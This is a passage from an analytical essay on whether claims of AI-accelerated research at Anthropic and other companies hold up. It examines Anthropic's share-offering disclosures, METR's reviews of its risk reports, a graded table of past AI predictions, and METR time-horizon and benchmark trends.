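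But the warning could also have harmed Anthropic. It gave regulators a reason to restrict the company's models and future plaintiffs a document to quote. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that, around the same time, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order may have had nothing to do with the essay, but it shows what a company can lose when officials decide that its models are dangerous. Favaro and Clark also played down their own best figure on engineers' output. And Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he had an AI company to promote.

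Both accounts can be true, since a company may sincerely believe something that also helps it sell shares. The essay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders think AI could soon build its own successor, but much weaker evidence that they are right. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and those who own its shares have little reason to question that expectation. The risks of publishing were also much the same whether or not the belief was correct. Suppose Anthropic would have published such a warning with 90% probability if AI were within three years of building its successor, and 70% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3. The essay's measurements need separate treatment, because Anthropic could not have produced them through belief alone.

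### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The section warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026) highlighted in Fortune in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors ever to appear in such a filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misbehaving AI as an ordinary technical problem. They disagree largely because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's usual view of its mission.

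The list of risks reveals little about what Anthropic expects to happen. A company can get into serious trouble for leaving out a risk and very rarely for including one, so its lawyers will include nearly anything. Statements about what has already happened are more informative, and Anthropic revised several of those within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the paragraph on acceleration:

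- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. This version also said that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy.
- On 10 November it said that it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

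The law may explain the change on 2 November. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Few companies would volunteer that they had missed an acceleration in their own work unless they had, so this admission is strong evidence that Anthropic did. It is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic would raise the alarm in time.

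The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The company meets it if capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that comes from hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic may either "observe or expect" the doubling.

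People could still be in charge of the work at that point. The policy contains a separate test for a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the company said the model did not seem close to passing that test. It also said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing a day later because the filing relies on expectations about later models.

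Some outsiders had already gone further. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line. She relied on the policy's wording and a public report by METR, where she works, but she took no part in METR's investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

The way Anthropic disclosed its decision counts against the idea that it was advertising. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news first appeared in the second amendment to a very long legal document. METR had published its findings five days earlier, which may have made silence riskier. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A buyer suing over the forecast would probably have to show that the company didn't believe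 it or had hidden something important about its basis.

A likelihood ratio of about 3 seems reasonable for the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic or soon will. This assumes a 60% chance that the company would make this statement if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false, and both numbers are guesses. The ratio should be much closer to 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic did not say that progress would keep getting faster with researchers and computing power held fixed.

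### Reasons to understate

Three months before that filing, Anthropic had publicly reported a smaller speed-up, writing in its August 2026 risk report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors, reporting that AI had made research significantly faster but that Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

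METR then compared the public report with a private version. According to Zinner, it thought the public report understated the acceleration, and it calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of about 1.97. The published statement was therefore literally true, but Anthropic could have written the same words if the factor had been 1.2 or 1.6, so readers could not tell from the statement which of these figures was right. A reader who assumed 1.5 would have thought Anthropic was getting 18 months of progress a year, when its private figures implied almost 24.

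A figure of 1.97 is also too close to the threshold to be sure which side Anthropic was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming information it had no duty to disclose, provided that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Still, a company that is unusually open in general can give a misleading impression of one important number.

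METR had also found problems with the previous report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's weaker models, automating research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, there would have been a 5% chance of that result if 17% of their colleagues disagreed.

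One person had left a question blank, and Anthropic counted the blank as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what the company reported later in the year. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

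Both mistakes made AI look less important to Anthropic's research than the evidence justified. Haste or ordinary caution could explain them, and two reports are too few to show a pattern. But an AI company has several reasons to understate its progress.

Anthropic's own safety policy gives it a reason to understate its progress. Once it meets the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and carry out more demanding safety tests. These measures take time and money, so a company close to the threshold has an incentive to conclude that it is just below it. Regulation creates a similar motive, because a company that announces that AI has doubled its pace of progress gives an argument to legislators who want to slow it down.

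Companies also have a reason to keep their evidence secret, since explaining exactly how AI speeds up their research would help rivals do the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where redactions had affected them, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. They also can't assume that the hidden evidence all points one way, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

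The likely direction of the bias therefore depends on the company's audience. Anthropic has reason to sound optimistic to investors and restrained in a report on whether its models are dangerous. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the company's incentive, as when a safety report describes rapid acceleration or a pitch deck admits slow progress. A start-up with no product has less to fear from regulators and more to gain from hopeful investors. It may keep its methods secret, but it has little reason to understate its prospects.

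## How have earlier promises about AI turned out?

Researchers have been predicting since 1950 when human-level AI will arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed, so it is possible to check whether people with money at stake predict worse than people without. Of the thirteen predictions in the table below, seven overestimated the pace of progress, three underestimated it, two were about right, and one is too vague to grade.

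### Rules for grading

Grading a prediction should start from the speaker's exact words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code, and people who repeated this often dropped the "may". The grader also needs to know when the speaker made the prediction and when it was due. A prediction that comes true after its due date still counts as a miss, but the length of the delay is worth recording, because a forecast six months late is far more useful than one thirty years late. The record should also include the speaker's financial stake.

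Selection bias is the hardest thing to control for in a list of past predictions, because people remember spectacular failures and companies advertise their successes. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes two further biases, both towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

These cases are not a random sample. Herbert Simon's forecasts and Japan's Fifth Generation project are famous because they failed. Elon Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman made their forecasts while running companies that stood to gain from them. The mathematics forecasts and the one by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, are included because they turned out too low. One forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting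 group, the AI Futures Project, and another comes from Ajeya Cotra's yearly forecasts. In the table, "too high" means AI progressed more slowly than predicted, and "too low" means it progressed faster.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Speaker's stake | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Academic reputation | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Too high |
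| 1965 | Simon: machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | Academic reputation | Still false in 2026 | Too high |
| 1981 | Fifth Generation: computers that converse, translate and reason | About 1992 | Public funding | Fast specialised hardware, little of the rest | Too high |
| 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Chief executive and largest shareholder | None by the due date | Too high |
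| 2021 | Professional forecasters: 12.7% on the MATH benchmark | June 2022 | Prize money for accuracy | 50.3% | Too low |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | None in AI companies | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| March 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Founder of xAI | False at the due date | Too high |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Chief executive and co-founder | About 50% at Anthropic in October | Too high |
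| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | None in AI companies | 74.5% | Too high |
| April 2025 | Zuckerberg: perhaps half of one project's development done by AI | April 2026 | Chief executive and controlling shareholder | No stated measure | Cannot be graded |
| October 2025 | Altman: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Chief executive | OpenAI says it succeeded | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
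| January 2026 | Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | None in AI companies | Up to 27 hours in November | About right so far |
| 2026 | Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | None in AI companies | Roughly 2 times at Anthropic | Too low |

### Simon, expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Simon was one of the founders of AI research. In a 1957 speech based on his work with Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both took about forty years, four times as long as he predicted. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, the following year.

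Herbert Simon wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Sixty-one years later, they still can't. Seeing, walking and understanding a children's story turned out to be much harder to program than logic. Early AI programs had proved theorems and solved puzzles, which people find difficult, so it was natural to assume that skills people find easy would follow.

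Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists, were a commercial success for a while in the 1980s. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which components each customer's order needed at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many of the companies then failed. Their systems were expensive to update and broke down on cases the rules didn't cover, and ordinary computers became cheap enough to replace the special machines that ran them. Investors who had paid for something much more general lost money, even though the technology was useful to Digital.

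In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build computers that could hold a conversation, translate, interpret pictures and reason from stored knowledge. It produced fast parallel machines for logical inference, but faster inference did not give computers common sense. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was ending without reaching its most ambitious goals, and that the trade ministry was offering the software free to anyone. A programme can meet some of its engineering targets and still fail if those targets don't address what is holding back the larger goal.

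### Musk and the moving date

In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure." The company raised more than $2 billion within two weeks. It had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. In June 2025 it began a small paid service in Austin, with an employee riding in each car.

Musk has also kept moving his date for superhuman AI. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year", about ten weeks before his company xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted it would arrive by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

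The 2024 forecast failed on any ordinary reading of "smarter". Even in competition mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, the leading systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while several teenagers solved all six. The forecast doesn't define "smarter", so somebody could still defend it by pointing to the things AI already did better than anyone. Musk also said only "probably". If he meant 60%, one miss is weak evidence about his judgement, but the 2020 forecast had already failed.

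### Amodei on 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, a week after Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually too, and gave no date for that.

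Greenblatt checked the claim seven months later, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He read it charitably, as a prediction about Anthropic alone, and still judged it wrong. He estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code merged into the company's codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company might have been close to that if one counted single-use scripts.

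By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's off-the-cuff figures don't deserve much trust, and that precise statements in Anthropic's formal documents deserve more.

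Later figures support that advice. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". Four months later, Anthropic gave an official figure of more than 80% for merged code. Anthropic would probably have published a figure as high as 99%, although "more than 80%" does not rule it out.

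The official figure is still remarkable, because the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei missed his date but was right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size, so by mid-2026 he was closer to the truth than someone who had dismissed him altogether. John Gruber saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he decided that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code. His guess covered everything AI writes, including code that nobody keeps, so it doesn't settle the narrower question about merged code.

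Greenblatt also scored Amodei's forecast against his own. He interpreted Amodei as giving a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, which left 35% for what actually happened. Greenblatt estimated that his own forecast would have scored a little over one *bit* better, meaning that it gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or a little over 70%. This difference is modest, and someone who had thought the two men equally good forecasters should now favour Greenblatt by about two to one.

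Zuckerberg's prediction from the following month can't be scored. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him saying AI would do "maybe half the development" of one project within a year. Development could mean lines of code, hours of work or finished features, and AI's share could be very different in each.

### Altman's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). This goal is weaker than a forecast because he attached no probability to it.

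OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition is reasonable, but OpenAI chose it, made the measurements and announced the result, so the assessment was not independent.

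The evidence OpenAI published shows very heavy use of AI. In mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they also had far more computing power.

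These figures measure activity more than results. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but OpenAI had counted the time agents spent running, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. The success rates are more relevant. They generally rose between January and July across tasks of different lengths, though an AI system judged the sessions and unclear cases were left out. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A human intern needs help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it leaves open how well the system handles work lasting several days.

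Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI has a good case that it built the intern it promised, but it is still far from building the researcher.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

The scenario *AI 2027* included many numbers so that its predictions could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. At that pace, a change predicted to take twelve months would take about eighteen.

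The headline figure depends on how the graders averaged the predictions. Across all fifteen, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead and reported the less flattering result. That is to their credit, but it also shows how much freedom graders have even when every prediction is a number.

The worst miss in AI 2027 was on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5%. Progress on coding time horizons was either almost exactly as fast as predicted or only two-thirds as fast, depending on which of two curves is used, because the graph originally published contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

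The scenario's milestones for the end of 2026 give mixed evidence. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by then, and on one of its curves, models complete 120-hour tasks (about three working weeks) with an 80% success rate. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached at most 27 hours, with a success rate of only 50%. That is far behind the scenario, even allowing for METR's newer and harder tasks.

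On research speed, however, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this several months ahead of the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison is rough because METR measured the overall pace of progress and attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI. If AI caused at least half of the increase, it made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The scenario's writers had lengthened their timelines during 2025, when progress looked slow.

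### Forecasts that were too low

Cautious forecasters have underestimated AI progress more in mathematics than in any other subject. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI system would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best systems scored about 7% when the forecasts were commissioned. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%.

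Olympiad problems are much harder. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had given 8% in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave at least 16%, so Yudkowsky beat Christiano by at least one bit. Greenblatt beat Amodei by about the same margin, but Yudkowsky won by expecting faster progress than his opponent, and Greenblatt by expecting slower.

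Predicting when a particular problem will be solved is even harder. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied AI forecasts, used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They thought its age suggested that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. They were right for fourteen years, until a proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. An estimate based only on how long the problem had gone unsolved could not account for mathematicians getting help from AI.

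Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is useful because he had been right to doubt Amodei the year before. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) gave the speed-up at that time as 1.15 or 1.2 times. He thought AI was making engineers about 1.6 times as fast, but that bottlenecks elsewhere in the research limited the overall gain. He also thought better algorithms accounted for only 60% to 80% of AI progress.

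METR's central estimate for Anthropic, about 2 times, is well above Greenblatt's range, so the right grade for his forecast is probably "too low". But METR's interval was wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom, with AI responsible for just over half of the increase, AI's own contribution would be about 1.15 times, and Greenblatt would be right. He had already begun to revise his views before METR's report. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he now expected a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, with large returns.

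Cotra's case shows the risk of grading a forecast early. In January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, so her original forecast looks good and the correction looks much too high. The companies' unreleased models may do better, and METR's tasks have become harder since February, so the final result could still change.

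### What Armstrong and Sotala found

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the speaker gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. That distance is convenient because it is soon enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction before the speaker retires. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the speaker's expected death, so the popular joke that researchers predict AI just in time to save themselves from death is unfair.

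Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not whether they were an expert. The study had apparently treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts and the other 33 as the non-experts. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

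Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's actual field:

| Speaker | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed in it. The groups are small, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

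The study has other limits. Only 15 of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that these resembled the rest, but only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not be among them. The database also appears to count Donald Michie's survey of several dozen computer scientists in the early 1970s as one prediction, although most of them thought human-level AI was more than forty years away. And the most common prediction, that AI was 15 to 25 years away, may still prove right for some of the later forecasters. If made in 2010, it meant AI would arrive between 2025 and 2035, which no longer seems implausible.

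The study's account of when experts predict well has held up better than its statistics. Experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI has had that practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new idea, which they can't. A company that promises a date for self-improving AI is assuming that most of what remains is steady work.

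### Does the type of claim or the speaker's stake matter?

The accuracy of a prediction seems to depend on the type of claim. Four of the twelve graded predictions promised broad human abilities or full autonomy: Simon's in 1965, the Fifth Generation's, and Musk's two. All four were too high. Of the five about a test or contest, two were too high, two too low and one about right. If the seven predictions that were too high had been spread at random among the twelve, there would have been a 7% chance that they included all four broad ones. This evidence is weaker because the categories were chosen after the results were known.

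A plausible reason for the difference is that a test has a fixed set of questions, so researchers can work on whatever the models get wrong. Full autonomy requires a system to handle everything that comes up, including rare problems nobody thought to test. A million robotaxis, for example, would have to cope with every odd junction in the country.

There is less evidence on predictions about the share of work AI would do, because only Amodei's can be graded. Predictions of profit are rarer still. Tesla estimated in 2019 that each robotaxi would bring in about $30,000 a year in gross profit, but that depended on robotaxis that did not yet exist. Revenue has tended to exceed predictions. AI Futures Project notes that forecasters in a separate survey overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench in 2025 and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

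The speaker's stake makes less difference than one might expect. Musk, Amodei and Altman made four of the graded predictions while running companies with something to sell, and three were too high. Of the other eight, four were too high. If stakes made no difference, at least three of the four company predictions would still have been too high 42% of the time. The result depends heavily on Altman's prediction of an AI research intern. If a stricter grader rejected OpenAI's own measurements and counted that prediction as too high, all four company predictions would be too high, which would happen 14% of the time if stakes made no difference.

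The effect of a financial stake is also hard to separate from the effect of the type of prediction, because both of Musk's predictions were about things that nobody has forecast well. Simon owned no AI company and made the worst error in the table. A financial stake may matter more after the due date, when the speaker has a reason to say the prediction came true.

Twelve cases are too few to estimate the rate of overestimation precisely. Even if they were a random sample, seven overestimates out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 85%. The sample isn't random, and the cases aren't independent, since two come from Simon and two from Musk.

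Larger collections of forecasts are slightly more informative. The annual State of AI Report has made public forecasts about the field since 2018, and its *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. Counting only full hits, the success rate is 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The report grades its own forecasts, but it fixes them in advance and publishes the failures. Still, a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because easy predictions raise it.

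*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions. It finds three on track, four either open or too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade.

State of AI Report lists picking the right trend but the wrong company as a common failure. For example, its writers expected Apple to lead in on-device AI. Someone forecasting the whole field can treat that as a near miss, but an investor who bought shares in the wrong company can still lose money.

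## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

AI progress has sped up since 2024 on tasks that a computer can check. AI probably caused part of the latest speed-up, at least at Anthropic, but it is hard to establish how much because Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret.

### Time horizons

METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

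METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. It then plots the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. A constant doubling time appears on this plot as a straight line, and a shrinking one as a line that bends upwards.

Two data points give a rough check on the new figure. The best public model had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only about 7 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to 47. The two points therefore support a faster pace, though not quite as fast as METR's own estimate.

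METR also changed the tasks in between. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same model could score 20 hours on one set of tasks and 30 on another.

Much of the speed-up is also older than the November report. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. Time horizons therefore show one clear speed-up, beginning around 2024, and no obvious second one during 2026. This makes them harder to use as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

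A second speed-up could still be hidden in the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to METR's results and found that the curves matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. The results are not yet enough to determine whether the doubling time is constant or slowly shrinking.

Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks is a less serious problem. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) wrote that different conventions for timing people could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it tested. At the current pace, a factor of 1.25 equals a little over a month of progress. If the factor is the same for every model, it shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling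 time.

The most important limit is that the doubling time of 3.6 months applies to checkable tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on thousands of coding problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, but nobody can automatically mark a choice of research direction. The doubling time may therefore be of little use for predicting how soon AI will be able to choose its own research projects.

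### How to test for a change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of test than time horizons do. If progress is steady, the best score rises along a straight line, so an acceleration should appear as a bend. But a curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. A fair test compares how well each predicts results that the analyst left out when fitting them.

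Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. They applied the test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

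Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but not on WeirdML. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for getting answers right, and from using more computing power on each answer. Human researchers developed both methods, so AI progress can double in speed without AI doing the research.

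WeirdML may not show the speed-up because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies had not trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up would be hard to detect.

Even a careful test can mistake a one-time jump for a lasting acceleration. In an invented example, an index rises 15 points a year, jumps 7 points when one unusually large model comes out, and then resumes rising 15 points a year. A straight line fitted to the twelve months around the jump will have a slope of 25.5 points a year, 1.7 times the true rate. An analyst who chooses the start date after looking at the graph is more likely to make this mistake, because the date that gives the most striking acceleration will usually look like the right one.

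Saturated tests, on which the best models already get nearly everything right, add noise. The ECI and similar indexes work from the odds of a correct answer, which double when a score goes from 98% to 99%, just as they do when it goes from 50% to 67%. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky answer at 98% can therefore count as much as 17 more correct answers at 50%. If a company starts tuning its models to well-known benchmarks halfway through the period, its scores will also rise faster, even if its customers notice no difference.

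Release dates can make progress look faster or slower than it is, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. If a company cuts that delay from four months to one over a year, outsiders will see 15 months of progress in 12, and progress will seem a quarter faster than it was. If a company starts holding its models back for longer, its progress will seem to slow down even if it hasn't.

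### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided the release-date problem by working inside a company. Its assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, though METR neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees.

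METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
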